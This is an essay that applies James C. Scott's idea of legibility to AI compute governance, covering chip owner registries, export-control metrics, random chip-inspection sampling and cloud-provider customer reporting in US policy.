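# Making computing power legible: chip registries, cloud reporting and location verification

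## James Scott's account of legibility, and why computing power attracts it

In AI policy, compute means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are high-end processors, such as Nvidia's H100, made for data centers. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since 2022, and governments and researchers have proposed several ways to track them. A chip registry would list each advanced chip and its owner. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over a network, would have to identify their customers and report some of them to the government. Other schemes would check a chip's location, for instance by timing its response to a signal.

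Chip registries, cloud reporting and location verification would each let an official learn from records what hardware exists, where it is or who uses it, without visiting a data center. Governments have sought the same kind of knowledge about land, forests and people for centuries. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott, a Yale political scientist who had spent years studying peasants in Southeast Asia, described how governments got this knowledge and what went wrong when they relied on it too much. He called something legible if a distant official could identify, count and compare it from records. He came to the idea while trying to explain why states so often treat people who move around, such as nomads and runaway serfs, as a nuisance. Officials could not find them, and so could not tax or conscript them.

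### What the premodern state did not know

Seventeenth-century French kings claimed absolute power but had little idea what their subjects owned. Many communities did not pay the taille, the main direct tax on land, and none paid more than a third of its assessment. To fill the gap, the crown sold offices, extracted loans that it might never repay, and billeted soldiers on towns, often ruining them.

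Weights and measures were also hard for the state to interpret because they varied from place to place. A pinte held 0.93 liters in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Lords took advantage of this by lending grain in small baskets and taking repayment in large ones, and one historian estimates that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. Commoners knew what was going on, and their petitions on the eve of the Revolution called for equal measures. The clergy and the nobility did not raise the subject. Local practices that were opaque to the state therefore benefited some people, but often not the peasants.

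### From a village field to a line in a register

Scott explains what a land survey does by imagining a village pieced together from real ones in Southeast Asia. Families may grow only certain crops on certain plots in the main season, and every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to family size and the number of able adults. After the harvest the fields become common land, where anyone may glean or graze fowl. Whoever planted a tree owns its fruit, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a storm brings the tree down, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbors take the branches and a poor villager may take the twigs. The villagers understand these rules, but a tax official cannot tell from them who should pay the tax.

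A cadastral map is an official map that links each plot of land to an owner. To make one, the government first defines a holding as a bounded parcel with one legal owner, who may use it, sell it or leave it to an heir. Surveyors then measure every parcel in the same way. For a Dutch land tax of 1807, they all had to use the same measurements, submit their instruments to periodic inspection and draw at a scale of 1:2,880. Each parcel gets a number, and a property register links that number to the person who owes the tax. Assessors add a soil class, the usual crop and an assumed average yield. A clerk in the capital can then add up land he has never seen by district, soil or owner, and get totals that nobody in any village knew. Scott finds the same three operations wherever officials make facts of this kind. They settle on a common unit, sort and count every case by that unit, and combine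 the counts into new facts.

The map leaves the land inside each boundary line blank. A field recorded as wheat might also supply bedding straw, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms. Officials knew this but left it out because it would have complicated a simple formula. Swedish surveyors drew fields as more regular than they were because a small kink in a boundary did not affect the result. Some arrangements could not be mapped at all. On a large Norwegian farm, each household held a share of the farm's value rather than a particular piece of land. The map also goes out of date, and Scott compares it to a still photograph of a river. Owners die, heirs divide fields and people dig canals, and clerks' corrections accumulate in the margins until the surveyors have to start again.

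A map that describes the land badly does harm mainly because the state acts on it. Courts accept the register as proof of ownership and the tax office sends its bills accordingly, so people have to arrange their affairs to match, and a right that has no place in the register is hard to defend. When the British settled land rights in India, they made the people who paid the land tax full owners, and millions of cultivators and laborers lost their customary access to the land. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks and interpreters who understood French title deeds sometimes became landlords of whole villages. Scott attributes the power in such cases to the people who use the map, who have courts and police, rather than to the map itself.

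Scott distinguishes between facts on paper and facts on the ground. The two can differ in any register, and the gap tends to come to light when somebody needs the register most. Before the First World War, Russian reformers set out to turn the peasants' scattered strips of land into compact private farms. Some peasants registered the change but went on farming their strips as before. When war came and the government needed grain and draft animals, officials still did not know who had what, so their levies ruined some farmers and left others with hoards.

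### Trees, windows and names

The book opens with scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony, which shows how long the harm from a simplification can take to appear. In the late eighteenth century, officials wanted a reliable estimate of how much timber their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching color, then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to count the trees of each size. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and drew up tables that foresters could use to estimate the stock and growth of a whole forest.

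After counting the trees, the foresters planted forests to fit their tables, with a single species, often Norway spruce, all of one age and in straight rows, and they cleared the underbrush. James Scott acknowledges their early success, while Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, treats the story as comedy. One rotation of trees could take eighty years, and the first was so profitable that forestry schools around the world taught the German method. Peasants immediately lost grazing, food and medicines, but the foresters' losses came in the second rotation. The first spruce had grown on soil built up by the old mixed forest. With the dead wood gone, and many of the birds and insects with it, little replaced what the trees took out. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 percent. Foresters eventually hung nest boxes for birds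 that had lost their hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies.

People react faster than soil does, as a French tax on doors and windows showed. France taxed houses by the number of these openings from the 1790s until 1917. The idea was clever because larger houses have more openings, and an assessor could count them without going inside. Peasants then built and rebuilt their houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury recovered the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but the effects on the health of people living in the dark rooms lasted more than a century.

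Permanent surnames helped states identify people, as parcel numbers helped them identify land. A tax collector in medieval England might find that 90 percent of the men in a population shared six first names. In 1427 the Florentine state tried to list its subjects with their wealth, land and ages, and found that most had no family name. A third of households in the city declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so second names became rarer with distance from the tax office. The project failed and officials went back to the old system. The Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, had more success in 1849. He issued a catalogue of surnames and gave each town a few alphabetical pages of it, which is why in some places whole towns took names with the same first letter. Most Filipinos today have surnames from the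 catalogue. Priests and officials had to refuse any document that used another name. The lists were forecast to cost up to 20,000 pesos and to raise revenue by at least 100,000 pesos a year. But clerks seldom recorded people's old names, so officials could no longer trace property and tax payments back beyond the change.

### When legibility turns dangerous

Scott calls records of this sort state simplifications, because they keep the features an official needs and drop the rest. He lists five traits of the facts they contain. The facts concern only what interests officials, are nearly always written down as words or numbers, and are static. Most are aggregates, such as a literacy rate. They are also standardized, since cases that differ in every respect cannot be averaged. He credits many of the officials who use these simplifications with great sophistication.

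It is easy to come away from the forests and the dark houses thinking that the book condemns record-keeping. Its thesis about catastrophe is narrower. Soviet collectivization, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers in villages each required, on Scott's account, four things at once:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society by means of state simplifications;
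- high modernism, his name for a strong confidence that planners can redesign society on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state willing to use its full force to carry out the design;
- a civil society too weak to resist.

Legibility is part of the administrative ordering of society, and it gives the state the capacity for large-scale social engineering. A full-scale disaster needs all four elements, so legibility is necessary but not sufficient. Scott writes that the state's simplifications are by themselves "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft," as necessary to welfare and freedom as to a despot. Even high modernism could do good in parliamentary countries where planners had to bargain with organized citizens.

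Scott argues that the great schemes failed because they suppressed practical knowledge that they relied on. He calls this knowledge metis, a Greek word he uses for know-how that is hard to write down as rules. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can almost halt a factory by following its regulations to the letter, because production depends on many habits and improvisations that no regulation contains.

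Scott does not think that a state's ignorance keeps people safe, because an illegible society hinders any effective intervention, "whether the purpose of that intervention is plunder or public welfare." Universal vaccination requires lists of people. American health officials could identify AIDS and Legionnaires' disease as new illnesses because a network of hospitals sent them comparable reports. Scott later gave an everyday example in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2010 exchange about the book. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Locals manage well with these names, but the state's name for the road, Route 77, helps rescuers find someone injured in a crash there.

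The book's darkest example of such knowledge is a map that the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under German occupation, produced in May 1941. Each dot stood for ten Jews. The map drew on a compulsory registration, business records and the unusually thorough Dutch population registry. The authorities eventually deported sixty-five thousand of the city's Jews. Scott insists that the records only gave the Nazis the means to carry out a purpose they already had, and that the same map could in principle have guided deliveries of food.

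### What the critics say

The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admired Scott's attack on central planning but complained that it was not new. Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had argued decades earlier that planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot, and DeLong thought Scott distanced himself from them for fear of looking like a free-market libertarian. This objection is mostly about whom Scott credits. DeLong's more substantial objection is to Scott's claim that markets flatten local variety much as states do, which he calls "at best undemonstrated." He argues that people buy tasteless tomatoes because they are cheap, and that practical skill is found throughout modern capitalism, even in the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan.

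DeLong's contribution to the Cato Unbound exchange goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, than anything in his review.

To Scott's claim that local knowledge shields people from the state, DeLong answers "perhaps" and "sometimes." He gives the example of the emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, also headed Justinian's administration for a time. In a surviving letter, one of Apion's tenants, legally a free man, addresses Apion as lord and calls himself a wretched slave. Justinian's inability to see into the countryside does not seem to have freed the tenant. DeLong concludes that a state that cannot see its society cannot protect anyone from the local strongman.

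Others in the exchange argued over standardization. The economist Donald Boudreaux pointed out that Social Security numbers let strangers lend to one another, and that premodern states knew little about their subjects, yet their societies were not free. Timothy Lee, a technology scholar, replied that the harm comes from compulsion. He noted that internet addresses are as uniform as any cadastral grid, but people adopted them by choice and can still stay hard to find. Scott accepted that standardization can bring large gains in wealth and freedom, and held that coercion comes in degrees. His example of extreme coercion was the Dutch in Java, who invented a "Chinese" category and governed people by it until they came to live according to it. He put language at the other end of the range, because no academy manages to control it.

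*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* may make the most damaging criticism. It likens Scott's four conditions to a list of causes for a wildfire: overgrown brush, a dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist. It argues that the arsonist does not belong in the same category as the brush, so the book should have criticized authoritarianism first and legibility a distant second. Scott partly concedes this when he says that the mixture becomes potentially lethal only when an authoritarian state joins in. In his defense, the brush is there before the arsonist arrives. The Dutch built their population registry for ordinary administration, but they could not choose who would use it in 1941, under German occupation. Anyone who designs a register has to consider who might control it later as well as who controls it now.

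Scott also denies two charges that readers still make, that he romanticizes local custom and that he rejects the state. The customs of his imaginary village include sending childless wives back to their home villages in a famine, and he describes the state as the basis of both freedom and unfreedom. Outside the extreme cases, he asks only that people weigh an intervention's benefits against its harms.

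### Whether legible societies have more capable states

Political scientists have since tried to measure the legibility Scott described. Lee and Zhang used the accuracy of national censuses, first in *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013) and again in a 2017 article. People who do not know their exact age, or whose age an enumerator guesses, tend to be recorded as 30 or 45 rather than 31 or 44. The more the ages in a census bunch at round numbers, the less the state knows about its people. In the 2017 article, states with more accurate censuses also did better at collecting taxes and providing public goods. Lee and Zhang argue that this is partly because officials who can see who has not contributed can stop people from free-riding on everyone else. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, reached a similar result for taxation using cross-national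 statistics and the histories of Argentina and Chile. These correlations leave some doubt about cause and effect, because a state that already collects taxes can afford a better census.

In *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe (2025) worked with a new digital property database in Liberia and randomly varied the content of tax notices. Notices with the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the share of owners who paid from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only when the notice also spelled out the penalties for not paying. The scheme covered its cost within a year, and the effect lasted into the fourth year. Most owners still did not pay, and being able to identify them is of little use to a government that does nothing about those who ignore its notices.

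The gains can also fail to reach the central government. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land survey that Napoleon began in France and argues that, in unstable political conditions, its effect on revenue may have stayed local. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) examines the role of intermediaries in colonial Mexico. Rulers with poor records let local elites govern and give up revenue and control by doing so. With better records, rulers can monitor these elites, and replacing them with state officials becomes more attractive. Chip distributors and cloud companies are in a position similar to that of the local elites, since they know far more than any ministry about who uses the hardware.

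A study of gazetteers, the regional encyclopedias of imperial China, complicates Scott's contrast between official records and local knowledge. Li, Liu and Ma (2026) examined 267 prefectures and found that gazetteers helped the state extend its power into the provinces between 960 and 1911 by recording rich, specific local detail. Standard measures were only part of what made those provinces governable. The result supports Scott on the value of local detail, but it also shows a state using that detail.

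### Why computing power is easy to count

An AI chip multiplies and adds large grids of numbers very fast, which is most of what training or running a neural network involves. This work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, though developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 FLOP as the size at which developers had to report a training run. A run of that size on 30,000 H100s would take 10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) seconds, or about 96 days.

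Export officials need to rate the chip rather than the job it runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because multiplying by bit length is meant to offset the difference in speed. The rating helps determine whether an exporter needs a license for a given destination.

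Analysts add up a mixed stock of hardware by converting it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. The unit plays a role similar to that of the *Normalbaum*, the standardized tree that German foresters used to estimate the timber in a forest. Nvidia's older A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, counts as about a third of an H100. Converting by arithmetic speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for some tasks.

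The usual case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare compute with the other main ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, and find four properties that make it the easiest to govern:

- It is detectable. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power and need heavy cooling.
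- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can copy it again.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and rate their speed.
- Few firms make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

The surveyors and census takers in Scott's history lacked these advantages. Quantifiability means that computing power can be recorded in a common unit. Because only a handful of manufacturers make the chips, a register could begin at the factory, where every chip of a model is already alike, whereas the Prussian foresters spent decades growing trees that matched their tables. Detectability offers some hope of checking the register against the chips that actually exist. Excludability makes it possible to back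 the register with a penalty, and Okunogbe's tax notices achieved little without one.

The same H100 can help to train a frontier model, predict the shapes of proteins or answer customers' complaints. A register giving the chip's owner and address would not show how it is used, just as a cadastral map does not show how people use a parcel of land. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that controls on compute can intrude on privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. People disagree about how much surveillance the benefits would justify, most sharply over plans for an international agreement to account for nearly all AI chips.

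BIS's export rules have also prompted redesigns, as the door-and-window tax did. Its first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia lowered the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its arithmetic speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test and introduced TPP. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a low TPP but more memory than the original H100 and is better suited to running models than to training them.

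## Registers of who owns each advanced chip

BIS decides who may buy an advanced chip, but it has no list of where the chips are after export. Exporters tell it quantities and end users when they apply for a license and when they ship. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these figures add up past shipments and do not show how many chips a building holds now. An inspector who finds 3,000 chips in a data center abroad may not know whether there should be 3,000 or 5,000. A chip registry would give the expected number, provided that someone updated it at every transfer.

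### How the proposal grew

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early registry, mainly to help governments check that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules, rather than to stop smuggling. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would read the snapshots on a random sample of chips. Inspectors would need a complete list of chips to sample from, because an owner could evade the checks by keeping a secret stockpile off the list. This list would be a "chip owner directory" covering data center AI chips. An international consortium of governments would run it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its members.

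Later that year, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a narrower registry, run by BIS and covering only exported chips. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of a license that BIS would normally grant, and BIS would check a random sample of chips to see whether they were still where they should be. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a broader registry, in which producers, sellers and resellers around the world would report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors could use the ledger to find diversion and decide who was liable. The researchers presented this as an option, and disagreed among themselves about which of their options were desirable. They also wanted to resolve questions first about privacy, exemptions for small users and what an oppressive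 government might do with the registry.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed a more modest requirement to notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership, which BIS could impose under its existing powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a worldwide registry as part of a "pause button" for the largest training runs. The resulting records might look much alike, but CNAS's would help enforce export controls, while the worldwide registry would help stop AI development.

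Congress has since taken up a version of such a registry. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the text of the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chips with "the location and current end-user" of each. The department could demand the information it needs for this from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) listed the act among three chip bills that might join the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that three such bills needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The final wording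 may differ from Huizenga's June text.

### One chip, from factory to scrap

An H100 bound for a data center in Malaysia begins as part of a silicon wafer at a TSMC plant. Shavit would put monitors on the production lines, which is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with fine enough features. More firms can cut up the wafers and package the chips, so each handover needs a record, and the last holder is responsible for any wafer that disappears. The finished chip carries a unique number, often burned in so that an inspector can read it both on the chip and through software. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add an identifier that is cheap, resists tampering and does not harm the chip. They worry less about "ghost chips" from an undeclared factory, because a plant anywhere near the leading edge is so hard to build.

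Nvidia reports the first sale. The buyer may be the final user, or it may be a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro, or one of a few large distributors, in which case the first owner listed in the register will never run the chip.

Resale is the weakest point in a chip register. Distributors usually sell to resellers, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as many small firms around the world. Each would have to report its own sales, and if one fails to, the register still shows the previous owner. Foreign resellers are liable under US law if they break the export rules, but investigating them requires access to company records abroad. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a US registration policy before the 2024 election, found clear precedents for requiring American companies to report transfers, but none for requiring two foreign companies to report a transfer between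 them. The US government could extend the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad, and threaten to cut off companies that did not comply. The group expected American allies to object strongly to this.

Then technicians install the chip in a server. A register of owners doesn't have to record this step, but a register of locations needs an address from the owner or the data center. BIS already has a small arrangement of this kind in its Data Center Validated End User program, which approves particular data centers abroad in advance. Operators must keep inventory logs and report every six months, so an entry can be half a year out of date even if everyone obeys the rules.

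If the owner later moves the chip across a border, the move is a reexport, and the 2025 CNAS proposal would require a notice. A move between the owner's buildings in the same country involves no border crossing or change of ownership, so a register that relies on such notices keeps the old address.

Repairs also make a registry out of date. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and each replacement would change a serial number on the list. Under one of the tracking options in Huizenga's text, a company headquartered in the United States may attest that it has continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

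When a chip fails permanently, its owner has to report it. The register can therefore still list dead chips that owners forgot to report, or omit working chips that owners falsely reported as dead. Shavit proposes investigating any owner who reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

The record is most reliable at the factory, where a handful of large companies count their own output carefully, and deteriorates over the years until it depends on one owner reporting on itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the compute rules and voluntary arrangements of the European Union, the United States and Britain also relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking them.

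### Who keeps the list, and what goes on it

The designs differ in their keeper, in the chips they cover and in what counts as one entry.

| Design | Keeper | Coverage | One entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | International consortium | Data center AI chips worldwide | A chip and its owner |
| CNAS, 2023 | BIS | Exported controlled chips | A chip and its owner |
| Sastry and colleagues | Left open | New leading-edge AI chips worldwide | A transfer of a chip |
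| Huizenga | Commerce Department | AI data center chips outside the United States | A chip, its location and its end user |
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | US government | Very large computing clusters | A cluster, its location and its total computing power |
| Data Center Validated End User program | Operators, who report to BIS | Approved data centers abroad | The inventory of a site |

An article in the magazine Asterisk judged a government agency the most plausible keeper of a chip register, though it also considered an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog. A government can punish false reports, but only within its jurisdiction. Rival states might trust an international body, but they would first have to agree to create it. The manufacturer already has the chips' serial numbers and the names of its direct customers. In December 2025 Nvidia announced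 Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America notes that the tool could indicate which country the chips are in. But if Nvidia kept the register, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would have to report on its own customers.

What a register can be used for depends on which chips it covers. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, which makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling to China, but such a register wouldn't show how much compute an American AI company owns. The exemption would leave out many chips, since the CNAS working paper cites a report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, mostly to American firms. Other registers would open an entry when a chip is first sold. Nvidia and AMD have over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so Convergence Analysis thought that a rule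 on sellers would need only two or three companies to comply. But most other designers keep their chips and sell access to them over the cloud. A register that starts at the first sale would miss those chips, and only a count at the factory would include them.

The executive order applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, with fast links between the machines. Such sites are few, and their huge buildings make them easy to check from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors monitoring both sites and chips but relying mainly on chips. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centers, so a small site may be part of a larger run. A hidden data center may also be hard to find, whereas all the chips come through a narrow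 supply chain. Chip records that include addresses can also be added up by site, but individual chips cannot be identified from a list of sites.

Registry proposals usually exempt small buyers. Shavit leaves out gaming hardware and would exempt individuals who own a few data center chips. The CNAS working paper suggests exempting purchases of perhaps eight chips or fewer, but only while small purchases remain a small part of the market. Any such threshold gives some buyers a reason to stay just under it.

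### Chips sold before the register opened

Each of these lists would start out missing chips that had already been sold, and the number missing grows each year without a register. In 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his plan needed, and that governments might be unable even to locate some of them. The CNAS working paper put the number of exported controlled chips at about a million.

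Officials could reconstruct part of the list from old sales and export records, but these identify only the first known buyer, who may have resold the chips. Officials could also hold a census. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips and inspectors visit to count them, after which cameras or other monitoring would track the declared chips. Smugglers have much more reason than honest owners to avoid declaring their chips, so the census would be least complete for the chips that worry officials most. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department check chips already exported, but it requires information only about chips "being exported" or transferred, so an old chip that stayed with its owner might never be reported.

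Another option is to wait. Old chips fall behind new ones, and Shavit expected the unregistered stock to matter less over time. Until then, it limits what anyone can conclude from the register. A developer who brought together 100,000 unregistered H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. Even if the register showed nothing suspicious, it could rule out only runs too large for the unregistered chips to perform.

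If an old chip is registered today, its entry will not show its earlier history, such as whether it was smuggled in 2024.

### Calling chips in at random

BIS could not inspect every chip on the list, so the CNAS working paper proposes random checks. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to mail those chips to the nearest office of the US Commercial Service, which has about 30 suitable posts abroad. Staff would check the number, look for tampering, examine the shipping receipt and send the chip back within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip and would also use embassies and consulates. The deadline is meant to make it hard to bring a chip back from China or Russia in time without attracting notice. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its present and past owners, visit the site or temporarily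 bar the owner from buying more.

The number of requests BIS needs depends on *d*, the share of an owner's registered chips that are missing. A random request lands on a chip that is present with probability 1 − *d*, so the chance that *n* requests find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. With 10 percent missing, 22 requests give 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 percent. With 1 percent missing, 22 requests would find a missing chip only about 20 percent of the time, and BIS would need about 230 to reach 90 percent. When *d* is small, 90 percent confidence takes about 2.3 ÷ *d* requests.

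The number of requests needed barely depends on the size of the stock. About 230 are enough for an owner with 20,000 chips or two million, provided that 1 percent are missing in each case. The working paper applied the same formula to the whole world, to test whether smugglers had taken 10,000 chips, enough for a large AI cluster, from a stock of one million. That is 1 percent, and repeating the test every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. If the stock grows to ten million, the same 10,000 chips are only 0.1 percent of it, and the number of inspections grows tenfold. Either way, BIS would inspect roughly one chip in 2,000 each year. The paper estimated that a program with capacity for 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10 million to $12 million, mostly for staff.

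These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The draw is random and nobody can predict it. Huizenga's text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable ways to keep track of chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objected to the same wording in an earlier version, since a visit on a known date gives a cheating owner time to prepare.
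- A missing chip always fails the test. Substitution is possible, and Avellar and Grunewald would train the receiving staff to recognize it.
- A chip that is present always passes. If couriers or clerks made 2 percent of honest owners miss the deadline, 230 requests would produce four or five failures with no smuggling at all, and investigators would have to sort them out.
- The stock is much larger than the sample. For a small owner the formula slightly overstates the work. If 10 chips out of 100 are missing, 20 requests are enough, because BIS would not ask for the same chip twice.
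- The missing chips are on the list. BIS cannot draw a number that nobody registered.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began using much broader information about each country. Officials can use random requests to check whether the register is accurate about the chips it lists, but they would need other evidence, such as factory output or intelligence, to learn about unlisted chips.

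BIS would also learn little about any one company from a worldwide sample. At one request per 2,000 chips, a firm with 2,000 chips would receive one request a year on average. If a tenth of its chips were missing, BIS would have only about a 10 percent chance of noticing that year, and if all of them were missing, about 63 percent. The working paper therefore proposes sending more requests to risky buyers and fewer to trusted cloud companies. This is sensible, but BIS would then have to weight the results, because they would no longer come from a plain random sample of all chips.

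The burden on owners looks small, though larger than it did in 2023. The working paper estimated that about 5 percent of data center chips fail each year, so owners would already be replacing a hundred chips for every one BIS called in. The supercomputing study that Avellar and Grunewald cite implies they would be replacing about nine. The extra work would still be modest, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it had the chip.

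Using the same list to detect training runs, Shavit's original purpose, would take far more work. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90 percent probability and ten million chips in the world, would take 232,000 inspections a year. That is about 46 times as many as the working paper proposed for the same stock, because a training run can use far fewer than 10,000 chips and inspectors have to find a chip that saved a snapshot at the right time. Shavit thought about 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

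### What the state borrows from the manufacturer

A chip registry links each numbered chip to its owner, as a cadastral map does for parcels of land. Surveyors had to create the parcels before they could count them, but an H100 leaves the factory standardized and numbered, so a government that opens a register is largely copying Nvidia's records. Scott found three operations behind official facts: setting a unit, counting, and combining the results. Nvidia has set the unit and begun the counting, so the state mostly has to do the combining.

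This removes much of Scott's worry. A chip, unlike a wheat field or a forest, has no unseen living processes that a serial number could harm. Chip designers can still adapt their products to the rules, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. Huizenga's text leaves them some room to do so, because it doesn't require tracking of products not "designed or marketed" for AI data centers, and sellers decide how to market their products.

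In other ways a chip is harder to register than a field. An official who doubts an entry in the land register can go and inspect the parcel, but a chip may no longer be at its last known address. In this respect chips are more like Scott's nomads and runaway serfs. Landowners also had a reason to register, because courts accepted the register as proof of ownership. Asterisk cites cars and company shares as precedents for a chip registry, but a driver needs license plates to use the road and a shareholder needs to be on the books to collect a dividend. An H100 runs just as fast unregistered, so its owner will keep the entry up to date only if the registry's keeper can offer a benefit, such as the right to buy more chips, or threaten a penalty.

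Scott's worry still applies to the people around the chip, whose arrangements, unlike the chip itself, are not standardized. One company may own it, another may run the building, and many customers may rent time on it. The working paper covers the case of an owner who has no physical access to the chip, and makes that owner responsible for arranging its return with the firm that does. The parties' claims overlap, like those on the fallen tree in Scott's imaginary village, and whoever designs the register has to choose which claimant it lists. Shavit's directory would name the owner, while Huizenga's would record the current end user.

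The choice matters because officials will demand that the registered owner produce the chip within two days, and will investigate if it does not appear. The registered owner could be a firm that sold the chip honestly a year ago to a buyer who never reported the sale. The firm would then have to prove that the register was wrong, which is an example of Scott's gap between facts on paper and facts on the ground.

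Nvidia's records also reflect what the company needed to know. They cover models, quantities and direct customers well, but have little detail on sales from distributors to resellers and between resellers. Smugglers are most likely to get chips through those sales, so officials would have to build that part of the register themselves, using reports from small firms in countries where the officials have little authority.

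## Customer checks and reporting by cloud providers

A chip register can be accurate and still not show who is using the chips. Suppose a cloud company owns 20,000 H100s in Virginia and rents half of them to a startup in Singapore, which trains models for a client somewhere else. The register still lists the cloud company because the chips haven't been moved or sold. The startup has remote access, meaning it uses the chips over a network without holding them. Users can also change quickly, since a cloud customer may rent a thousand chips for only a few days.

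Huizenga's text would record the current end user of each exported chip, but for a rented chip that record could be out of date within an hour. Governments have therefore turned to cloud providers, which must keep an account for every customer to bill them. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Under such a rule, officials track accounts rather than chips.

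The United States has tried this several times since 2021.

| Measure | Who collects or reports | About whom | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | US cloud providers | Foreign account holders | None | Needed a rule to take effect |
| Proposed cloud rule (January 2024) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and their owners | None for identity checks; left open for training runs | Not made final |
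| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) and proposed reporting rule (September 2024) | AI developers and owners of large clusters | Themselves | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 per second for a cluster | Order revoked in January 2025; rule not made final |
| Chip export rule (January 2026) | Exporters seeking licenses for China | Buyers and the buyers' remote users | Chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 | Took effect on January 15, 2026 |

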